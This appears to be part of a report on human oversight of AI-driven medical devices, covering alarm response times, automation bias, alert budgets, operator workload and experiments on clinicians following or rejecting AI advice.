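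detection + alarm + noticing + deciding + commanding + halting < time to harm

The time to harm runs from the start of the fault to the last moment when stopping the device would still prevent the injury. With drugs, that moment can come long before anyone sees a symptom. Insulin already under the skin, for example, keeps working for hours after the pump stops.

Suppose a robot is moving a cutting tool toward a blood vessel 5 mm away. The surgeon is already watching, so no alarm is needed. The surgeon takes 1.0 s to see the mistake, decide and press stop, and the arm takes another 0.1 s to halt. The tool therefore keeps moving for 1.1 s, and it stays clear of the vessel only if its speed is below 5 ÷ 1.1, or about 4.5 mm/s. At 20 mm/s it would travel 22 mm before stopping. A limit of 4.5 mm/s leaves no margin for a slower response. If the surgeon needed 2 s, the tool would have to move at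 less than about 2.4 mm/s.

A faster tool needs an automatic limit. If a separate checker can detect within 0.05 s that a tool moving at 20 mm/s has come within 5 mm of the vessel, the tool travels another 3 mm and stops 2 mm short. The checker's estimate of the vessel's position must then be accurate to within 2 mm, which is difficult because soft tissue shifts when an instrument pulls on it. If the robot can't locate the vessel that precisely, it can slow down near the vessel instead. Covering the last 30 mm at 4.5 mm/s takes nearly 7 s instead of 1.5 s, which seems an acceptable delay.

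An insulin pump usually allows much more time. Suppose a fault makes the pump deliver too much, and the wearer has 30 minutes before the excess becomes dangerous. The sensor reports every five minutes and the software waits for two odd readings, so detection takes 10 minutes. All figures in the table are illustrative.

| Step | Wearer awake | Wearer asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Pump detects the fault | 10 min | 10 min |
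| Alarm starts | 1 min | 1 min |
| Wearer notices | 2 min | 20 min |
| Wearer decides what to do | 3 min | 5 min |
| Wearer suspends delivery and the motor stops | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | 17 min | 37 min |

A wearer who is awake has 13 minutes to spare, but one who is asleep responds 7 minutes too late. Triggering the alarm on a single odd reading would save 5 minutes, but the sleeping wearer would still be 2 minutes late and there would be more false alarms. It would be better for the pump to suspend delivery automatically if nobody answers within 10 minutes of the alarm starting. Delivery would then stop after about 21 minutes, even if the wearer stayed asleep.

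In its guidance on closed-loop devices, FDA asks manufacturers to consider the user's reaction time when a fallback mode depends on a person, and to verify that users can respond. The average reaction time is a poor basis for this because if a device allows only the median response time, half of responses will come too late.

### How quickly nurses answer alarms

Studies of ordinary bedside monitors give the best idea of how long a hospital alarm may go unanswered. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and timed the response to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on a general ward.

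Of the alarms nurses heard about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the ward needed no action, because they were either false or correct but called for no treatment or consultation. The more of these alarms a patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours, the longer nurses tended to take to respond to the next potentially critical alarm.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: median response | Ward: 90% answered within |
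|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

The slow responses matter most for design. In the middle group in intensive care, nurses took at least 17.8 minutes to respond to a quarter of the alarms, so a fallback mode that was safe for only ten minutes would often have stopped being safe before a nurse came.

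Alarm fatigue, in which people stop reacting to alarms because so many are meaningless, would explain this pattern, but so would a heavy workload. A restless or very sick child may set off more alarms and also keep the nurse busier, and the study was too small to separate the two explanations. It also took place during the day on weekdays, and the researchers preferred to enroll patients with high alarm rates.

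Nurses can respond slowly to alarms without being neglectful. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that in a larger video study of 38 nurses and 100 patients at the same hospital, nurses took an average of seven minutes to respond to alarms, but under one minute when the alarm was actionable. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms* describes another study, in which nine nurses chose not to respond to 67% of alarms. The reason they gave most often was that the situation was reassuring, for instance because a medical team was already in the room.

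These nurses seem to have been good at predicting which alarms mattered, perhaps because they knew which children were unstable. That skill may help less with a device fault, because a closed-loop pump can fail on the most stable patient on the ward, whose alarms the nurse would reasonably answer last.

Response times also depend heavily on where staff are. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* examined a neonatal unit with private rooms. Nurses were already in the room for about a third of critical alarms. For the rest, a nurse came within 90 seconds only 26% of the time. By contrast, Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) recorded average responses of 13 to 43 seconds, depending on the alarm's priority, in one adult intensive care unit in Istanbul (*Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*). The hospital's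 other units in the study averaged about 46 seconds for low-priority alarms and 57 for medium-priority ones. A manufacturer can't assume that one hospital's figure applies everywhere.

A new device also adds alarms to an already noisy room. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* cites a study in which only 7.6% of infusion pump alarms pointed to a real problem, compared with 36.2% of alarms from all devices. Nurses may therefore treat an alarm from an AI-controlled pump like any other pump alarm, even if it is reliable.

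### Taking over from the machine

An operator who has reached the device still needs time to take over the treatment, and medicine has few direct measurements of how long this takes. Companies in Japan began promoting automated anaesthesia systems in 2023, but according to *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection*, the need for anaesthetists to switch modes by hand has been largely overlooked.

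Research on cars gives a rough idea of how much reaction times vary. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton found that drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control from an automated car when nothing was urgent (*Secondary Tasks Delay Takeover Time in Automated Vehicles*, Claims Journal, 2017). People would probably react faster in an emergency, and a surgeon already watching the instruments has an advantage over a driver who isn't watching the road. But the slowest driver took more than 13 times as long as the fastest, and a device has to be safe with operators at both extremes. In the robot example, even the fastest driver's 1.9 seconds would lower the maximum safe speed to 2.5 mm/s.

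Choosing experienced operators doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), an experiment with non-medical robots, novices stepped in at a clear sign of trouble, such as a robot stuck near a wall. People who knew the robot gave it more time to recover on its own. Waiting avoids needless interruptions, but it's dangerous when a robot is near a blood vessel. In the Philadelphia video study, nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues.

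The robot can also request help. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested this on a surgical research robot that handles soft tissue. Software estimates the control program's uncertainty and passes control to a person when it is high. The surgeon then doesn't have to watch constantly and guess what the robot will do next. The handover should shorten the response to faults that the software recognises. If the control program mistakes one duct for another and the uncertainty estimate is low, the robot won't request help, so the surgeon still has to watch the most dangerous steps.

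### Four ways automation slows people down

FDA names four hazards that arise when people work with closed-loop devices: complacency, automation bias, loss of situational awareness and skill degradation. These hazards slow different parts of the operator's response.

Complacent operators monitor a device less often or less carefully because they have come to trust it, so they notice problems later. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the automation is very reliable. In one experiment the paper reviews, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

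Improving the AI can make operators less vigilant, so that they catch a smaller share of its remaining errors. Suppose a device makes 100 dangerous errors a year and its operators catch 90 of them in time. A better version makes only 20, but the operators have relaxed and catch 10. In both cases, 10 errors reach patients. The real effect may be much smaller, but a manufacturer shouldn't assume that operators will keep catching the same share of errors.

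Automation bias delays the operator's decision to act. Suppose an arterial sensor has slipped and a closed-loop pump shows a normal blood pressure, while an arm cuff shows a dangerously low one. A nurse who trusts the pump may repeat the cuff reading twice before responding to the low pressure.

An operator who has lost situational awareness no longer has an accurate picture of the patient or the device. When they take over, they have to rebuild that picture before making a decision, and sometimes they act on a wrong one. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, which analysed 200 incident reports, includes a case in which someone who didn't know a pump's operating mode accidentally gave the patient an extra dose.

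Even an attentive clinician can be slow to recognise a crisis. *Clinical triggers and vital signs influencing crisis acknowledgment* found that, in simulated emergencies, many anaesthesiologists acknowledged a crisis only when mean blood pressure was below 65 mmHg or the patient had deteriorated significantly. Those treating the patient and those only observing had similar thresholds. A closed-loop device that keeps the pressure just above 65 mmHg may therefore suppress the sign many clinicians wait for.

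Operators become slower and clumsier at giving the right command as their skills degrade. Health professionals interviewed in *What Training, Support, and Resourcing Do Health Professionals Need* worried that people using closed-loop insulin had fewer chances to practise adjusting their doses by hand, which they would need to do if the device failed.

Training can partly counter all four hazards. Lenz (2022), in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*, notes that FDA's draft guidance recommended letting trainees experience complacency and loss of awareness, and practise responding when the automation fails. Trainees will probably remember missing a simulated fault better than they remember a warning in a lecture.

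### Alarm priorities, limits and delays

Manufacturers can use alarm priorities to show staff how quickly they need to act. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* explains that, under the alarm standard IEC 60601-1-8, an alarm is actionable if someone is expected to intervene within a time window that depends on its priority. A manufacturer can set that priority according to how soon harm would occur if nobody intervened. A lost sensor on a blood-pressure pump might deserve high priority, and a syringe that will run out in an hour might deserve low priority.

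The Istanbul figures only partly support the idea that nurses respond according to priority. Before they were trained, nurses in one unit took an average of 13 seconds to answer red alarms, 36 for yellow and 43 for white, the lowest level. In the comparison units, nurses took longer to answer yellow alarms than white ones, and no red alarms occurred. The nurses in the first unit also scored only 16% on correctly identifying red alarms, so the first person to arrive may not know what is wrong.

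Alarm priorities also lose their value if the highest-priority alarms are often false. In a 30-patient sample from a study reported in AAMI's *Alarms Research*, only 34% of critical alarms were true, compared with 63% of those one level below. Staff in such a unit would learn to doubt the alarms that need the fastest response.

Small changes to alarm limits can remove many needless alarms. In the same study, raising the upper heart-rate limit from 120 to 130 beats per minute would have cut heart-rate alarms by more than half. The higher limit also delays warnings, so if a bleeding patient's heart rate rises by one beat per minute every minute, the alarm sounds ten minutes later.

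Delaying the alarm until a reading has stayed abnormal for a while has a similar effect. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less, so a 30-second delay would have prevented most of them. The delay would also leave the operator 30 seconds less to respond, which hardly matters for an insulin fault that takes half an hour to become dangerous but might matter a lot for a baby whose oxygen is falling quickly.

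Hospitals can also train staff to handle alarms better, with modest results. Topçu and colleagues placed a laminated reminder card under each monitor in one unit, and response times fell by 15% to 23% over 15 days. The study wasn't randomized, and charge nurses reminded staff to use the card, so it's unclear how long the gain would last. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses handled 38.9% of alarms effectively before receiving an alarm manual and 46.9% afterward.

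### Early warnings

An early warning gives the operator more time by sounding before the patient is in danger. Insulin pumps need one for failures of the infusion set, the tube and needle that carry insulin under the skin. When the set fails, the pump keeps running but the wearer gets no insulin, and the first clue is a slow rise in glucose.

*Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* describes an algorithm that looks for this pattern. On data from ten infusion sets in a closed-loop study at a diabetes camp, it detected both failures and gave 0.32 false alarms a day. Two failures are too few to estimate how often it would miss one. The false alarm rate is about 117 a year for each wearer, and about 39 of those would come during sleep if alarms were spread evenly around the clock and the wearer slept eight hours a night. Some wearers would accept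 that for protection against a serious complication, but others would switch the warning off.

Monitoring hospital patients involves the same trade-off. *From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors, found that scores calculated by an algorithm may warn staff earlier but often have a low predictive value, which means more false alarms. Having nurses review trends at set times avoids these extra alarms, but a patient who gets worse between reviews may go unnoticed until the next one.

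*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that the clinical team agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its illustrative example, software scores each patient in a 20-bed unit six times a day, giving 120 scores. If 5% of scores trigger an alert and one alert in five is useful, staff get six alerts a day, about five of which are not useful. If the unit will accept only two alerts a day and requires at least one in three to be useful, no more than 1.7% of scores can trigger an alert.

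The warning budget is useful because it shows the burden on staff early, but it should not be the only consideration. If the timing condition requires a warning and the model can't provide one within the budget, the manufacturer needs a better sensor, a slower device or an automatic limit. Raising the warning threshold to satisfy staff would only hide the problem.

### Showing what the device is doing and why

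A good display helps the operator decide faster. At the hospital where Bonafide and colleagues filmed, most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but it contained only the room number and the word "monitor". The nurse had to walk to the room to find out whether the child was in danger or had kicked off a sensor. A closed-loop pump could send a more useful message, such as "Room 12: arterial sensor lost, infusion holding at 10 ml/h, check the line".

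*Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* tested a smartwatch that helped nurses judge which alarms needed attention. The median response time to actionable alarms was 8.1 minutes without the watch and 3.3 minutes with it. Nurses also answered non-actionable alarms faster, and the time they spent with patients did not change significantly. Even with the watch, the longest response took 26 minutes, so a ten-minute fallback would still not be safe.

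The design of a display affects how much staff can take in at a glance. In the laboratory study *Avatar-based versus conventional vital sign display in a central monitor*, anaesthesia staff watched several simulated patients at once, shown either as numbers and waveforms or as animated figures whose appearance reflected their vital signs. After ten seconds, staff recalled an average of four more vital signs with the figures. Better recall doesn't necessarily lead to faster action, and the study didn't test whether staff would notice a device working too hard to keep a vital sign normal.

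On a closed-loop pump, a graph of the past hour's drug rate next to the blood pressure would show at a glance how much drug the pump has been using to maintain the pressure, which a steady pressure reading can hide. A short reason for each large change ("rate raised because pressure fell below 60") gives the operator something to check against the patient. An explanation takes time to read, so it should appear after the instruction the operator needs first.

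### How many devices one person can supervise

An operator with several devices may already be dealing with one when another fails. Suppose each device raises two alarms an hour at random times, and each alarm takes three minutes to handle. If the operator handles them one at a time, the average wait before they can start on a new alarm grows with the number of devices as follows.

| Devices per operator | Share of time spent on alarms | Average wait |
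|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 23 seconds |
| 5 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 6 minutes |

Increasing the number of devices by 60%, from five to eight, quadruples the wait. A ratio of devices to operators that works on a quiet day can therefore fail badly on a busy one. Halving the number of alarms shortens the wait as much as halving the number of devices, and is probably cheaper if most of the alarms are unnecessary.

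Heart-monitoring experiments have found a similar pattern. *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015) randomly assigned 42 technicians and nurses to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients in a four-hour simulation. One simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that kills within minutes. Response times rose with the number of patients, and the group watching 48 missed the 20-second target significantly more often than any other group. Even 40 patients may be too many for an operator overseeing closed-loop pumps, because the participants only had to recognise and report a rhythm, whereas a pump's operator has to treat the patient.

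In *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022) simulated dangerous heart rhythms in three hospitals. Staff responded faster when the monitoring station was on the same unit as the patients, and more slowly when nurses felt busier. Responses were also faster when an intermediary relayed the message than when the person watching the monitors contacted the nurse directly, perhaps because busy nurses are hard to reach. Segall and colleagues caution that they could not fully isolate these effects.

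Central monitoring can still work on a large scale. Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized cardiac telemetry monitoring slashes alarm fatigue, saves lives* reports that the clinic's unit monitored 99,048 patients in its first 13 months and sent 410,534 notifications to nursing units, about four per patient. The unit correctly notified the emergency team in 79% of critical events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Off-site cardiac monitoring activates intervention one hour earlier*. A manufacturer whose design depends on such a unit has to plan for the other 21% of those events.

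Adding a dedicated watcher may not improve outcomes much. *Does your telemetry unit need a monitor watcher?* compared two nine-month periods on a 26-bed heart unit, one with a watcher and one without, and found no significant difference in deaths or transfers to critical care. The study had about 1,200 patients in each period, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even so, faster detection helps only if the rest of the response is also fast.

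A manufacturer should therefore state the maximum number of devices per operator it has tested, along with the alarm rate and how far apart the devices were. A tested ratio of one nurse to four pumps is of little use to a hospital with pumps on two floors if the test pumps were all in one room.

### Checking that someone is attending

An attention check requires the operator to respond at regular intervals, so that an absence is noticed before a fault appears. The case for using these checks in medical devices rests more on reasoning than on clinical trials.

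If a device prompts the operator to confirm their presence every ten minutes and allows one minute for a response, the operator can be absent for up to eleven minutes before the device detects it. That is far too long for a moving surgical robot, which needs a continuous check, such as a pedal the surgeon must keep pressed. With an insulin pump, periodic checks would repeatedly wake the wearer at night. They suit treatments where some delay is tolerable and the operator is awake to respond, such as closed-loop sedation with an anaesthetist in the room.

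Periodic checks also interrupt the operator often. A nurse with four devices, each with a check every ten minutes, would have to respond 24 times an hour. A device can avoid many of these interruptions by skipping the check if the operator has recently used its controls.

Pressing a button soon becomes a habit and shows only that someone is present. A question that requires a look at the screen, such as whether the drug rate has risen in the past half hour, is a better test. A small continuing task keeps the operator more involved. *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2020) considers having drivers keep working the pedals, but calls this a step backwards in technology. The same objection applies in hospitals, since one purpose of a closed-loop device is to free staff for other work. A task with clinical value, such as examining the patient and confirming the target every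 hour, is easier to justify.

The manufacturer also has to decide what the device does when nobody responds to a check. Ending automatic control can leave a patient on a fixed drug rate with no one in the room, which may be more dangerous than leaving a normally working algorithm in control. The device should first alert a second person. Until someone arrives, a device with no sign of a fault should usually keep treating the patient, within tighter limits.

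## Helping clinicians reject wrong advice

When a device only advises, nothing happens to the patient until a person acts on the advice, and the clinician usually has time to think first. The clinician can still accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. Article 14 mentions only the first error, over-reliance, which it calls automation bias, and most experiments have tested for that too. Rejecting correct advice gets less attention, though it happened more often in at least one careful study.

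### Experiments with wrong advice

In the most cited experiment, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

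| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups scored almost the same. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists graded more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the beginners, but still got more than half wrong. These figures probably overstate the danger in practice, because clinics would not keep using a product that was wrong 30% of the time for long, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The radiologists also never graded the mammograms without suggestions, so nobody knows how many they would have got wrong on their own.

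A British team has since run a similar test with commercial software and an unaided reading for comparison. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience interpret 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with AI marks on the images. The researchers had chosen the set so that the AI missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

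The same readers improved on the AI's false alarms, where their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. One plausible reason is that readers can examine and dismiss a mark but have no reason to look twice at an unmarked area. If so, a manufacturer should worry more about its software's missed findings than about its false marks.

False alarms can still mislead beginners. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans, half of them with a false alarm from the software. Without the AI, the three inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings of the falsely marked spots. With it, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. Certain ratings fell from 18 to 14 among the moderately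 experienced readers and stayed at 19 among the very experienced. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports that misleading output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant breast images, while advanced residents' accuracy held steady. Experience seems to protect well against a false alarm, which an expert can inspect, and less well against an abnormality the software fails to mark, but this is a guess based on studies with only nine or ten readers.

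Pathologists show a milder effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The key decision was whether the figure was above or below 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 judgements (7%), the expert changed a correct decision to an incorrect one after seeing the AI's estimate, while in 29 the AI led the expert to correct a mistake. Yet the experts' average error in percentage points fell, so whether the AI helped depends on whether a hospital cares more about the accuracy of the estimates or of the decisions.

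A ten-second countdown did not change the 7% rate of spoiled decisions, but the average error in those cases grew from 19 to 28 percentage points. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary variation between sittings.

A low overall rate of harm from AI advice can mean that clinicians are vigilant, or just that the AI is seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of lung pathology software, reports that accuracy got worse after AI advice in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and that 12 of those were strict cases of adopting a wrong prediction. But the software was wrong only 120 times, so pathologists adopted its wrong prediction in about one in ten of the cases where it made one.

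For advice from language models, the cleanest test is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. Reasoning scores averaged 73.3% in this group and 84.9% in the group given advice without planted errors, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% and 90.5% of the time, respectively. If the whole gap in scores arose in the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according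 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the average for the flawed-advice group includes some physicians who never saw the errors.

The trial had no untrained group. It shows that training didn't make these physicians immune, and leaves open whether it helped.

Some of clinicians' tendency to follow wrong AI advice has little to do with AI, because people who are unsure also take advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

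### Rejecting right advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 decisions the physician was right and the AI wrong, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of them (35%). In another 171 the physician was wrong and the AI right, and the physician kept the wrong answer in 61 (36%). The rates were nearly identical, but because the AI was right in far more of these disagreements, rejecting good advice led to far more wrong answers than accepting bad advice did.

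Clinicians may openly say that they trust AI mainly when it agrees with them. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, half agreed that they trusted the AI when it matched their own reading, and 3.1% agreed that they trusted it when it didn't. An AI that clinicians trust only when it agrees with them can't correct many of their mistakes.

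Whether such stubbornness is a mistake depends on who is usually right. In a Singapore study of mammography, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, the AI was right in 67% of its disagreements with junior residents, 63% with senior residents and 55%, close to even, with consultants. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on children with brittle bone disease. Most of the radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76. The software may have trained on few such children, and a majority of several readers is also a better judge than any one of them alone.

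### When the pair does better, and when the AI does better alone

The best evidence that AI helps clinicians comes from screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by ordinary double reading. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, AI that marks possible growths in real time raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a Scottish study, reports 11 cancers diagnosed with AI support in addition to the 106 found by routine screening.

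All of these studies compare clinicians who have AI with clinicians who don't, so they don't show whether the AI alone would have done as well. Studies in which a clinician with AI clearly outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone are harder to find. The aneurysm experiment comes close. Readers with the software caught 97% of aneurysms, up from 88% without it. The software raised false alarms in half of the scans, but the readers rejected many of them and their specificity stayed at 79%.

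*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported the opposite result. Fifty physicians worked through complicated written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In two later trials, physicians did better with AI than without it, but according to *AI Consilium* (2026), they did not automatically outperform the AI alone in either trial.

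Imaging is not exempt. Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, tested a product made by the company that employs several of them. Thirteen US physicians raised their sensitivity from 54.2% to 88.5% with the software, and their specificity from 80.7% to 87.9%, a very large gain. The software disagreed with the expert panel in 12% of cases, so the physicians ended up about as accurate as the tool they were overseeing. When it overlooked an abnormality they followed it 70% of the time, and when it raised a false alarm, 76%. (Some of those errors they would have made anyway.)

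Sánchez attributes the split to how much work it takes to check the advice. When software marks a spot on a colonoscopy screen, the doctor can look at that spot. Checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same work as reaching it, and a doctor who could do that work reliably wouldn't have needed the advice. Sánchez calls this a hypothesis, since no trial has varied the effort of checking by itself, but differences within single tasks are consistent with it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on benign macrocalcifications, which are coarse calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses. In the ultrasound study, physicians often corrected the software about an organ on the wrong side of the body but seldom about misplaced great vessels, which are harder to judge from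 a still image.

The clinician also needs information that the AI lacks, as the radiologists looking at brittle bones probably had. Goh's physicians had only the same written case as GPT-4, which leaves a human overseer with little to add. At a bedside, the doctor can ask another question or examine the patient, so written cases may understate what clinicians contribute.

### A worked example: 1,000 cases

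In a hypothetical example, an AI reads 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong. A clinician reviews every output, catches 8 of the 20 errors, and also overrides 29 of the 980 correct outputs.

The AI alone would have made 20 errors. With a clinician overseeing it, 12 of those remain and 29 new ones appear, for a total of 41, about twice as many.

This clinician isn't careless. They accepted 97% of the correct outputs and caught 40% of the wrong ones. The trouble is that correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If the AI errs in a share *e* of cases, and the clinician catches a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overrides a share *w* of the correct outputs, oversight reduces the number of errors only if

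*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

Here *w* would have to be below about 0.8%, which means fewer than 8 wrong overrides in 980 cases. Improving the AI makes this condition harder to meet. If the AI erred in only 5 cases and the clinician still caught 40% of them, more than 2 wrong overrides in the other 995 would leave patients worse off.

Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful, which they rarely are. If the AI's 20 errors are all missed cancers, and each of the 29 wrong overrides sends a healthy person for needless tests, oversight saves 8 patients from a missed cancer but causes 29 needless recalls. (The patients in this example must have been referred with symptoms, because ordinary screening finds only five to ten cancers in 1,000 women.) Oversight is then worthwhile if a missed cancer is more than 29 ÷ 8, or about 3.6, times as bad as a needless recall. Most people would put the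 ratio far higher, and the table uses 50.

| | Missed cancers | Needless recalls | Total errors | Harm, if a missed cancer counts as 50 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| With clinician; every wrong override is a needless recall | 12 | 29 | 41 | 629 |
| With clinician; 8 of the wrong overrides dismiss a cancer that the AI had found | 20 | 21 | 41 | 1,021 |

In the last row, the clinician catches eight cancers the AI missed but dismisses eight it found. The total number of errors is the same as in the row above, but oversight no longer has a benefit. Before a manufacturer claims that oversight makes its product safer, it needs to know whether clinicians are overriding the product's wrong advice or its correct advice.

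Clinicians sometimes overrule an AI when it has correctly flagged a cancer. France's Institut national du cancer summarises a 2026 study of 50,000 women in two British screening centres, in which an AI replaced one of the two usual readers. Twenty-two readers settled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. They removed many of the AI's false recalls, but they also overruled it on some cancers that were found later. Google, which developed the tool, acknowledges the same problem in *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*.

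The example's catch rate of 8 out of 20, or 40%, is also realistic. Taib's readers found 39% of the cancers that their AI had missed. Without the AI they found 71%, which would be about 14 of the 20. The obvious thing to try is having the clinician look before seeing the AI's output.

### What the remedies achieve

The remedy with the longest record is asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on over-reliance in another field, cites earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. But Chanda's physicians all recorded an answer first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct ones. Answering first also gives up some of the time that AI saves. In the aneurysm study, where readers looked at the AI's marks first, they took an average of 136 seconds per scan instead of 179. A manufacturer could require an initial answer only in cases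 where a miss would be grave, and should have the software lock that answer so that later changes are visible.

Showing clinicians confidence ratings for AI advice had encouraging results in one randomised trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and half of the advice contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a confidence percentage and a traffic light based on ratings from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either could explain the difference.

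It may also overstate how useful the traffic light is. When half the advice is wrong, a red light is usually worth heeding. But if the same light were used on the AI in the worked example, and it flagged 90% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, it would flag 18 wrong outputs and 98 right ones. Clinicians would soon learn to ignore it, as nurses do with monitor alarms. Planted errors are probably also easier for other models to spot than a mistake that all of them share.

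Explanations have the worst record relative to how often people propose them. In Chanda's study, among physicians who started with the right answer, 23 of 25 resisted a wrong AI answer when none of its citations seemed to support it, but only 8 of 23 did when at least one citation seemed to. The physicians judged the citations themselves, and the citations were not assigned at random, so harder questions may explain some of the gap. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study in which explanations that contained errors increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses offered.

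Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work through 20 cases with no AI or with GPT-4 in one of three formats: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning group scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI, and the researchers think the explanations helped radiologists spot errors.

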